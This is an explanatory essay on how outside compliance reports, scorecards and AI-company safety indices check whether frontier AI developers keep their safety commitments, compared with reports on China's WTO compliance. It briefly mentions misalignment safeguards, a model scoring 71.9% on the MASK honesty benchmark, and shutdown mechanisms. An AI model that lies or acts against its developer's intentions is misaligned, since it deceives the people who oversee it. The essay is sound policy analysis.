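# Outside Compliance Reports as a Check on AI Developers' Safety Commitments

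## Outside compliance reports and what AI developers have promised

A compliance report is a recurring document in which an outside body states, commitment by commitment, whether a party has done what it promised. Governments and treaty organisations have written such reports for decades, on subjects such as arms control, trade and ozone-depleting chemicals. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many promises that a compliance report could cover. They have said they will test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them against theft, and hold a model back or add safeguards when the tests find something dangerous.

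A developer knows whether it kept these promises, but outsiders mostly do not. They see the product launch and whatever the company chose to publish with it, and a developer that tested carefully can publish much the same statement as one that rushed. There is some reason to expect rushed tests, since testing thoroughly takes time and a rival may be weeks away from releasing a competing model. A government deciding whether to legislate therefore has to guess whether developers are keeping their promises, and so does a developer that is willing to keep a promise only if its competitors do too.

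### The parts of a compliance report

Practice varies a good deal by field, but a full entry in a compliance report has six parts. To illustrate all six, suppose a developer has promised, "We test every major model for biological risk before release," and that it released five models last year.

The reporter (the body that writes the report) begins with the exact wording of the commitment, including its date and version. Developers revise their promises, so the reporter has to judge conduct against the version in force at the time. Most of the detailed promises are in safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all twelve developers provide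 for later revision. Anthropic has already replaced the version on METR's list.

Some commitments are worded in ways that leave little to judge. In a passage that METR quotes, xAI outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and it is hard to see what conduct could conflict with that. Amazon writes that its developers will apply safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold, but a company that never ran the evaluation would not violate that sentence on its own. Magic, a smaller company that builds coding models, committed to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models. That is much more useful to a reporter, who can compare the dates of the two events. The invented commitment is useful for the same reason, though the developer has not said what makes a model "major", or whether a preview for a few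 dozen customers counts as a release.

The reporter next chooses indicators, the observable facts that they will treat as showing whether the developer met the commitment. A sensible indicator here would be a record of biological tests for each model, dated before the day the first outside customer could use it. The reporter should choose the indicators before looking at the evidence, since it is easy to settle afterwards for whatever the developer happened to have on file. An indicator is also only a proxy, since a dated test record could describe three months of work with biologists or an afternoon of multiple-choice questions.

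The reporter then sets out the evidence. Suppose the developer published a system card (a document describing a model and its test results) with four of the five models, and each card includes biological tests. The fifth model was a cheaper, faster variant of one of the others, and the developer published nothing about its testing.

The finding is the reporter's judgement on the commitment: met, not met, or not determinable. For the four models with system cards, the reporter can write that the developer claims to have tested them and that nothing on record contradicts the claim. Whether this amounts to "met" depends on how much the reporter will take on trust, and a careful reporter tells the reader how much that is. For the fifth model, the right finding for now is "not determinable" rather than "not met". The developer promised to test but did not promise to publish, so a missing document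 is only weak evidence that it broke its promise.

The developer then replies, perhaps saying that the fifth model was a compressed copy of one it had already tested and so was not "major". A reply can correct factual errors. It also puts the developer's interpretation on the record, which may matter more in the long run. Readers can then ask whether excluding compressed copies is a fair reading of "every major model".

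In the next edition, a year later, the reporter checks whether the developer has defined "major", released another variant without publishing any tests, or changed the sentence to "We test our most capable models". If the sentence has changed, conduct that received a doubtful finding last year would receive a clean one this year, so the reporter should print the two wordings side by side. A one-off investigation doesn't include this follow-up. The prospect of follow-up also gives the developer's reply some weight, because a company that has promised to clear up a point knows that somebody will look again.

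A compliance report assesses a developer's conduct, whereas a model evaluation measures what a model can do. An evaluator might find that the fifth model gives a novice almost no help with a pathogen, but that finding doesn't show whether the developer tested the model before release. A model can also turn out to be dangerous even though the developer kept its promise to test it. Evaluations can still serve as evidence in a compliance report.

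A system card is a self-report. The developer decides what goes in, and nobody outside has to agree with the conclusions. A court ruling comes from outside and has more force than any report, since a court can compel testimony and impose a penalty. But courts wait for somebody to bring a case, decide only that dispute, and need a legal duty to apply, which voluntary promises often don't create.

### Compliance and adequacy, correctness and completeness

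A developer can comply with its commitments, meaning it does what it promised, even if those commitments are inadequate to manage the risk. The invented developer could comply fully by running a test that no model would ever fail. Real frameworks leave room for something similar. METR found that only seven of the twelve include an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, so that the results do not understate what it can do. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include them for halting development.

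Developers also set different thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model's help to actors with low to medium resources would add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Two developers could therefore test the same model, disagree about whether it needs stronger safeguards, and both comply with their own commitments.

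A reporter who checks only compliance gives an advantage to developers that promise little, because they have fewer commitments to break. One remedy is for the reporter to also assess whether the commitments are adequate. That assessment should probably be separate from the compliance finding, because adequacy is a judgement about risk on which experts disagree, while compliance is mostly a question of fact.

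Correctness and completeness are terms from nuclear inspection that apply to what a party declares. Suppose a developer gives the reporter a list of its five models with a test date for each. The list is correct if every entry is true, and complete if there was no sixth model. Checking correctness is a bounded task because the reporter only has to compare each entry with the underlying records. To check completeness, the reporter has to look for something that may not exist, and the developer's list doesn't help find it. The missing item might be a model the developer supplied privately to a single client, or a test it ran but left out because it disliked the result. Leaving out that test would mislead anyone relying on the declared results, even though the developer kept its promise to test.

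### Four levels of access

How well an outside reporter can check these promises depends on what it can see. A reporter working from the public record reads launch announcements, system cards, safety frameworks, press reports and the occasional leak. These sources are enough to check a promise to publish something, and to catch a developer contradicting itself, for instance when a system card gives a test date that falls after the launch. They rarely settle whether a developer ran a test as promised. The scores that several groups give to AI companies rest largely on public evidence.

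A reporter can also take measurements without the developer's help. It might buy an ordinary subscription and ask the released model several hundred questions about pathogens. If the model freely answers questions that any competent test would have flagged, the developer probably skipped the test, ran a poor one or disregarded the result, and the reporter can ask which. How useful such measurements are depends heavily on the kind of promise. A company that breaks a promise to stop emitting a gas leaves evidence in the air, but a developer that breaks a promise to test before release may leave no outside evidence, because testing happens inside the company.

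A reporter can learn more from documents that the party supplies. A developer might hand over test logs, internal memos and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. If the documents are genuine, the reporter could use them to settle the question of the fifth model quickly. But the developer chooses which documents to supply, so the reporter can do well on correctness and still know very little about completeness.

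Direct access means that the reporter can see the party's own systems, records, sites or staff. It can search the log of training runs for undeclared models, or ask the engineer who ran the biological tests what happened when a result came back high. Most of the gain comes from the reporter choosing what to examine. Direct access is seldom complete. The reporter may see one team's records and not another's, and a developer that granted access voluntarily can withdraw it. Readers therefore need to know what the reporter asked for and did not get.

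### What developers have promised

Developers have made their main voluntary promises in two sets of commitments to governments, in their own safety frameworks, and in two declarations of late 2026. None of these assigns an outside body to report regularly on whether developers keep their promises, though some come closer than others.

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more companies joined them that September. The signatories undertook to:

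- have people inside and outside the company probe their models for dangerous behaviour, including biological and cyber risks, a practice known as red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and with each other;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model;
- encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
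- publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models;
- do research on risks to society;
- build AI systems that help with major social problems.

Developers write the public reports in this list themselves, and the outside red-teamers examine models rather than compliance, so neither amounts to an outside compliance report. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, so an outside reporter would also need someone to decide which later models qualified.

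The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The companies agreed to be open about how they carry out these commitments, except where disclosure would raise the risk or reveal commercial secrets. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so.

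Anybody can check from the public record whether a company has kept its promise to publish a framework. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. If that count is complete, at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. All twelve frameworks contain something on accountability, which METR describes as intentions to set up internal and external oversight so that the company carries out its policy adequately. Such intentions are weaker than a commitment to let an outsider publish findings every year.

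The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security dates from 9 November 2026, when the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of governments and AI companies. Its full text appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers commit to disclosing the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to building mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They also commit to supporting testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that allows no independent testing can therefore say that it did not consider such testing appropriate.

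In a firmer passage, the signatories agree to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. How much this adds depends on which standards the authorities adopt. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Anyone reporting on compliance would find the repository very useful, but it would hold findings about models, and the signatories assigned nobody to report on whether they follow the Call itself. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the content but argued that such pledges fail when there are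 no regulators to follow them up.

Sources disagree about who signed the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies, the additional company being Sakana AI, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Anyone writing a compliance report on the Paris Call would first have to find out whether Sakana AI signed it.

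That problem is worse for the ten Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a September meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced them on 4 December and named participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* followed the BBC in calling several of the companies signatories, and added that it was unclear how far the principles bind anyone. The principles call for prudence at the frontier and for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a line saying that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", for which it would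 be difficult to choose an indicator.

The Ditchley Foundation states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system, and its announcement names no body to check anyone's conduct. The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors, and state and EU law also provide for outside checking.

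## Scorecards of AI companies built from the public record

Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments provided for anyone to check compliance, so academics and non-profit groups have done it. They have no special access. They read what the companies publish, sometimes send a questionnaire, and turn the results into scores or grades. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a compliance report. It assesses sixteen companies on each of the eight White House commitments, covering the fifteen that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. It was done only once, so it lacks the follow-up of a recurring report.

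### Thirty yes-or-no indicators

The White House text rarely states what would count as keeping a commitment. Wang and colleagues therefore broke the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a passage of the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, takes steps on privacy, and takes steps to protect children. They scored sixteen companies on every indicator, producing 480 scores.

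The researchers gave a company a 1 on an indicator if they found one of its own documents that was enough to show it had done what the passage calls for. Otherwise it scored 0, whether the document was too thin or they found none. They stopped collecting documents on 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they considered it fairer for companies to control their own scores through what they choose to publish. They searched mostly by hand, then ran an automated web search for each of the 480 company-indicator pairs to catch documents they had missed.

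Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the scorers assessed the company's flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic. This avoids having to decide which models the commitments cover, but it ignores all the others. Both companies have long since replaced those models, so the scores are best read as a record of what companies disclosed in 2023 and 2024.

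Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so this is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, and the whole team settled the remaining 117 scores by discussion. They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up, so they must have set some criteria after seeing the evidence, which a first attempt probably couldn't avoid entirely. They released a reason for every score, so a reader who disagrees with a criterion can change it and score the companies again.

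OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The published paper's abstract gives the average as 54%, and its results section gives 53.3%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also how companies sell them. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI.

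The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Forum members may behave better, but they are also large companies with staff to document what they do. Membership alone also earned each of them two of the thirty points, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence of sharing information with other companies and of belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Those two points account for up to seven percentage points of the gap.

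### Why a zero can mean "not disclosed"

As part of the commitment on model weights, companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to notice when an employee is trying to steal or leak the weights. To score 1, a company had to show that it runs such a programme for its own models or AI services. Wang and colleagues explain each company's score in the longer version of their paper, and the reasons for the zeros differ a good deal.

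OpenAI, Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Microsoft all scored 0 on detecting insider threats. The scorers found no evidence of a detection programme at OpenAI. Meta had announced that it intended to detect insider threats but had not shown that it had begun. IBM and Nvidia provide related services to clients but did not clearly disclose that they apply them to their own models. Microsoft described no such programme for its AI services or Phi models.

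It would be a little odd if IBM sold this kind of protection and didn't use it for its own models. An outsider can't tell whether Meta's intention turned into a programme. OpenAI might have had no programme, or it might have had a good one and kept quiet, since describing how a company watches for insiders helps the insiders. The companies' promise to run a programme did not include describing it. On the terms set out in the previous section, the right finding for all five is "not determinable", but a score of 0 looks much more like "not met". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be keeping commitments without publishing evidence, but a reader who sees only the headline about eleven zeros could easily conclude that eleven companies leave their weights unguarded.

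A score of 1 needs similar caution. Anthropic was the only company to earn the insider-threat point on evidence, which was a mention of an insider risk programme in its own safety framework. Nobody outside the company checked that the programme was running or robust. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

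Scoring is also complicated when a commitment doesn't apply to a company. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks for weight security by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it was not a frontier developer. Yet the researchers also list Palantir among the eleven companies at zero, though no fact about the company had changed. Full marks for Palantir would leave ten companies at zero and raise the average from 17% to 22.9%, the figure in the paper's results section. Default points also helped raise the average for watermarking to 92.2%, since half of the sixteen companies did not make audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

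A company's silence is much better evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to publish, as in the sixth White House commitment, on public reporting. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published some safety results but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and Wang and colleagues gave them 0. These companies could reply that they had committed to publish dangerous-capability results only to the extent that doing so was responsible. But they would have to argue that publishing was irresponsible, whereas nobody had asked them to publish anything about insider threats.

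There is still a case for scoring silence as zero, because it gives companies a reason to disclose. If undisclosed conduct received the benefit of the doubt, a company could protect its score by publishing as little as possible, and the most open companies would draw the most criticism. Wang and colleagues seem to have a similar incentive in mind, since they recommend that future commitments require companies to publish what they did to meet each one. The zero works well as an incentive to disclose, but it is misleading as a finding about conduct. A scorecard could avoid most of that problem by printing "no evidence found" instead.

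Asking the companies can also reduce the number of unknowns. Wang and colleagues recount that in 2024 a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories how they had addressed each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. But the answers don't always settle whether a company kept a commitment. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, whereas the researchers counted only information shared beyond the public record. Their condition is sensible, but the White House text does not contain it, so Meta's reading isn't absurd.

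### Letter grades from two non-profits

The Seoul Commitment Tracker, from the watchdog group the Midas Project (2025), grades AI companies on their promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Any signatory without a framework at the deadline had broken that promise. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project announced grades for the original sixteen signatories based on the policies they had released. Ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

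The group also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. This criticism is partly about compliance, because the signatories had promised thresholds, and partly about whether the thresholds are good enough. Readers can't tell from a single letter grade how much each counted. In its announcement, the Midas Project quoted its own staff and none of the companies. The grades are now out of date. xAI, for example, published a fuller framework that August.

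The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a recurring assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, Summer 2026, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. It drew on company documents and investigative journalism, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies a letter grade for each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. They measured companies against absolute standards and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

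| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

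(The institute elsewhere gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+, but a score of 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 which that grade stands for.)

Experts can take account of the difference between a serious test and a token one, which yes-or-no scores mostly can't capture. But readers can only examine the evidence behind a B-, not trace how seven people got from that evidence to the grade, whereas anyone can dispute any of the 480 yes-or-no scores.

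The survey may be the more useful innovation, because it covered matters on which companies publish little, such as whistleblowing policies and the use of models inside the company before release. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it indicated that the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". An outsider would have struggled to learn this from a launch announcement. The answers are still self-reports, and the Future of Life Institute states that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies can also decline to answer. This was the first time since the first edition that xAI had not submitted a response.

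The institute treats some missing disclosures differently from Wang and colleagues. It does not assess how much companies invest in securing their model weights, because they so rarely disclose it, whereas Wang and colleagues gave eleven companies a zero on this subject. Leaving the subject out avoids an unfair finding, but it also means that companies lose no marks for disclosing nothing, and that readers of the grades learn nothing about one of the more important promises.

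Many of the index's indicators concern whether a company's practices are adequate, and others concern harms, military contracts or positions on legislation, so the index is not a measure of compliance. Several cover whether a company has made a promise at all. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can count in a company's favour, as can answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence before there is broad agreement that it is safe. This broader scope addresses the worry that a pure compliance check favours developers who promise little, but it also means that readers cannot tell from an F whether a company has broken its promises.

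The index contains compliance findings, but readers have to search for them. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed the Seoul commitments, and the institute found that neither had published a safety framework by June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline. That is about as firm a "not met" as the public record can support, but in the table it is only one of several factors in the two companies' low grades, alongside others such as benchmark results and whistleblower policies.

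### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project also follows individual releases. After OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the group alleged that OpenAI had breached its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Gallagher makes the case on the group's behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, so her summary of OpenAI's position comes from a critic.

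GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classified as "High" in cybersecurity under that framework. The disputed clause concerns the safeguards that a model at this level needs against misalignment, which means the model itself acting in ways its developer did not intend, as opposed to people misusing it. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

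The Midas Project reads the clause as applying to any model classified as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when such a model also shows long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a long task without supervision. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

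On the Midas Project's reading, the classification alone creates the duty, and nobody disputes the classification. The remaining question is whether the safeguards met the standard. OpenAI's remark on page 29 comes close enough to admitting they didn't that a reporter could fairly write "not met" and invite OpenAI to provide evidence to the contrary.

Under OpenAI's reading, the duty depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and according to Gallagher, OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate that. Neither the critics nor OpenAI can therefore show convincingly whether the condition held. The finding would have to be "not determinable", and it would stay that way for later models until somebody developed a reliable test. If this is what OpenAI meant, it complied only in the sense that nobody could prove otherwise, and the clause offers very little protection.

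The framework's wording, the model's classification, the release date and both statements in the safety report are public. Outsiders can also argue about which reading is more natural, as Mowshowitz and Adler did. They could not find out which safeguards were running inside OpenAI, how good they were, or when OpenAI adopted the narrower reading. If staff wrote that reading down months before the launch, the dispute is about a badly drafted sentence, but if it first appeared after somebody noticed the shortfall, it looks more like an excuse. Internal emails or the minutes of the release decision might well show which happened.

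However, access would not show which reading is correct. Settling that requires someone with authority to interpret the framework, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model ships. Because of the allegation, OpenAI's interpretation is at least on record, so a later reporter can compare it with any new wording of the clause.

The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the classification and the awkward remark on page 29. The group's complaint about Google is harder to verify because Google disclosed less. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on one reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When asked about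 this, a spokesperson said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. She may be right, but outsiders can confirm only the jump in the score, not which model was running or whether the extra evaluations took place before the update.

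By contrast, xAI's commitment was easy to check because it included a number. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on its own than in one that chats. As with OpenAI, the facts were hardly disputed, and the disagreement was about what the promise covered.

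### When the promise changes

A developer can also avoid a breach by revising the commitment beforehand. The most important example so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic originally committed to having certain safeguards in place, or pausing, if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability. In that version, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause when it could not meet the safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute describes what is left as a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors are doing.

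If a model crossed one of the thresholds before the safeguards were finished and Anthropic kept developing it, Anthropic would have clearly breached the original policy but might not breach the new one. A chart of compliance over time would then show an improvement even though only the policy's wording had changed.

People at Anthropic have given serious reasons for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, argued that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments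 while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's argument suggests a problem for anybody working from the public record. The pressure he describes affects how a company judges whether its model has a dangerous capability, and the company makes that judgement internally, on evidence that outsiders mostly don't see. A company bound by a strict promise may therefore appear to comply because it reads its test results generously. A looser promise might lead to more candid results, because less depends on them. This counts in favour of the revision, though it would count for more if somebody outside could check that the results had become more candid.

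The case against is that a promise that gives way under competitive pressure was of little use, because it was supposed to withstand that pressure. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pause commitments or made them depend on what competitors do. Commitments that depend on competitors are harder to report on, because a reporter must establish what several companies did in order to judge one.

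The institute's grades barely reflect any of this. Anthropic's overall grade is C+, as in the previous edition, and its framework still received the highest mark of the nine. That may well be fair as a comparison between companies, because the reviewers considered the framework the most detailed and credited its provisions for outside review. But someone who read only the grades would not learn that the central promise was gone. The institute calls for restoring it in the written recommendations.

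A company can also have two sets of promises. Shortly before California's SB 53 began to require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, Anthropic published a separate document for that purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Gallagher, it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stay in the voluntary policy. A reporter who checked Anthropic against the legal document would probably find it compliant, but would learn little about whether it keeps the promises most people have in mind.

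Developers can have good reason to revise a safety policy, since they learn as they go and a policy written in 2023 will contain thresholds that look silly three years later. But loosening a threshold in the week a test comes back high is more suspicious than loosening it well before any model approaches it. Outsiders can compare the two versions of the policy and date the change to the day, but usually only the company knows when the test result came in.

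## Reports on China's trade commitments

On 11 December 2001, China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers most of the rules of world trade. To join, it made hundreds of promises about tariffs, import licences, subsidies and much else, and in 2020 it made more in an agreement with the United States. Outsiders have reported on these promises for over twenty years, far longer than anyone has graded AI companies. They include a rival government, an international secretariat, and an economist working from customs data. Most had no more access to the Chinese government's files than the AI scorers had to company records.

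### The US Trade Representative's annual report

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) negotiates trade agreements for the United States and argues its cases at the WTO. The US-China Relations Act of 2000, which allowed the president to grant China permanent normal trade relations, also requires USTR to report on China on or about 11 December each year (section 421; USTR, 2024). The report must cover the commitments China made to all WTO members when it joined, and any it made to the United States alone. USTR released the first edition on 11 December 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2003) and the 2025 edition in March 2026.

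A committee of US trade officials invites written comments for each edition, and for the 2025 edition it also scheduled a public hearing, according to the law firm Foley Hoag's *USTR Calls For Public Comments And Announces Hearing On China's WTO Compliance* (2025). Officials also use reports from the US embassy and consulates in China and read China's published laws. Much of the detail comes from companies, which run into problems that don't appear in published laws. In 2003, GAO, the audit office of Congress, studied the monitoring effort and looked at how likely US companies were to contact various groups about their difficulties in China. A company that needs a licence from a Chinese ministry has a reason to keep quiet, so USTR may never hear about its problem.

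USTR's overall judgement has become much harsher. In the first edition, whose summary the USC US-China Institute reproduces, USTR concluded that China had "made significant progress" in its first year. In March 2003 Charles Freeman, a USTR official, told senators that China had taken positive steps on many specific commitments but that there were also causes for serious concern (Scoop, *Serious Concern about Some Chinese WTO Compliance*). In the second edition USTR found that China had failed to meet its commitments in important areas and had in some cases put up new barriers, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Compliance with World Trade Organization Obligations* (2004). When the 2024 edition came out in January 2025, the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, called China "the biggest challenge to the international trading system" (USTR, 2025).

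What USTR judged also changed. In 2002 it mostly asked whether China had carried out particular promises. Tai made a broader complaint, that China's state-directed economy ran counter to the norms and principles of the WTO, which could be true even if China kept every written promise. USTR therefore mixes compliance with adequacy in a document whose title mentions only compliance. USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) does put the adoption of market-oriented principles and compliance with WTO rules under separate headings, but it gives each only two or three pages. About fifty pages then cover "specific trade concerns", on subjects including industrial plans and potatoes, which USTR can raise without claiming that China broke a rule.

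Some older entries were more precise. The Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the relationship with China, described a deadline for China to drop certain conditions on companies that wanted to import or export, such as minimum capital and previous experience in foreign trade. China missed the deadline and kept imposing such conditions. Because the promise had a date and companies applying for trading rights would soon learn whether the conditions still applied, an outsider could confidently rate it "not met" without seeing anything confidential.

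USTR is also a party to the dispute. It negotiated many of the promises, it brings the case when it thinks China has broken one, and it answers to a president who may want a new tariff or a new deal. Governments that report on a rival's compliance with arms control treaties are in a similar position. A reporter with a stake in the dispute has some advantages. It has a reason to look hard, it can pay staff to read provincial regulations, and companies know where to send their complaints. But it decides which promises to emphasise and how severe to sound.

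Such a report is probably more trustworthy on particulars than in its overall tone. If USTR wrongly claims that a Chinese rule still contains a condition China promised to remove, China can refute the claim by producing the rule, but nobody can refute a phrase like "the biggest challenge" that way. Favourable findings from a rival would normally deserve extra weight, since they go against its interest. Those from 2002 need more caution, because the US government had recently argued for letting China into the WTO and had some reason to want the decision to look sensible.

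China rejects the reports. After the 2023 edition, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused the United States of misrepresenting lawful trade activities as "economic coercion" (Asia News Network, *US report ignores China's role in global trade*, 2024). The ministry has also started writing its own annual reports on US compliance with WTO rules. In the latest, released in October 2025, it complained of trade bullying and double standards in industrial policy, and it describes its assessment as objective (MOFCOM, 2025). Each government now regularly finds the other at fault, and a reader would learn very little about either country's conduct from the verdicts alone.

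### The WTO's own reviews

The WTO Secretariat, the organization's permanent staff in Geneva, is a more neutral reporter. In a Trade Policy Review, it writes a report on a member's trade policies and takes responsibility for the content, though it asks that member's government for information. The government writes a separate report. Other members then submit questions and discuss both reports with the government's officials. The largest traders, including China, go through this every three years, and smaller ones less often.

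The Secretariat can describe a subsidy programme in detail, but it does not rule on whether the programme breaks China's commitments. Under the review's rules, in Annex 3 of the agreement that set up the WTO, the review is not meant to serve as a basis for enforcing specific obligations or settling disputes, or to impose new commitments. In the terms of the first section, the review has evidence, a reply and regular follow-up, but no finding.

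A decent argument for this design is that a government will probably supply more information if its answers can't easily be used against it, and it is less likely to treat the Secretariat as an opponent. The same might be true of an AI developer dealing with a reporter who published evidence but no verdicts. The drawback is that readers have to compare the evidence with the commitments themselves, and most won't.

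Neutrality also doesn't give the Secretariat access to information. In its 2024 report on China, the Secretariat remarked on a lack of transparency in the government's support for industry. It can make that remark more credibly than USTR can, because it has no tariff to justify, but it still can't describe support that it has no means of seeing.

WTO members wanted a stronger review for China's first years of membership, so Section 18 of China's accession protocol created a special transitional review. The WTO's specialised councils and committees, and then its General Council, would examine China's implementation of its commitments every year for eight years, with a final review by the tenth year. This focus on China's own commitments made the review much closer to a compliance report. The General Council could also make recommendations.

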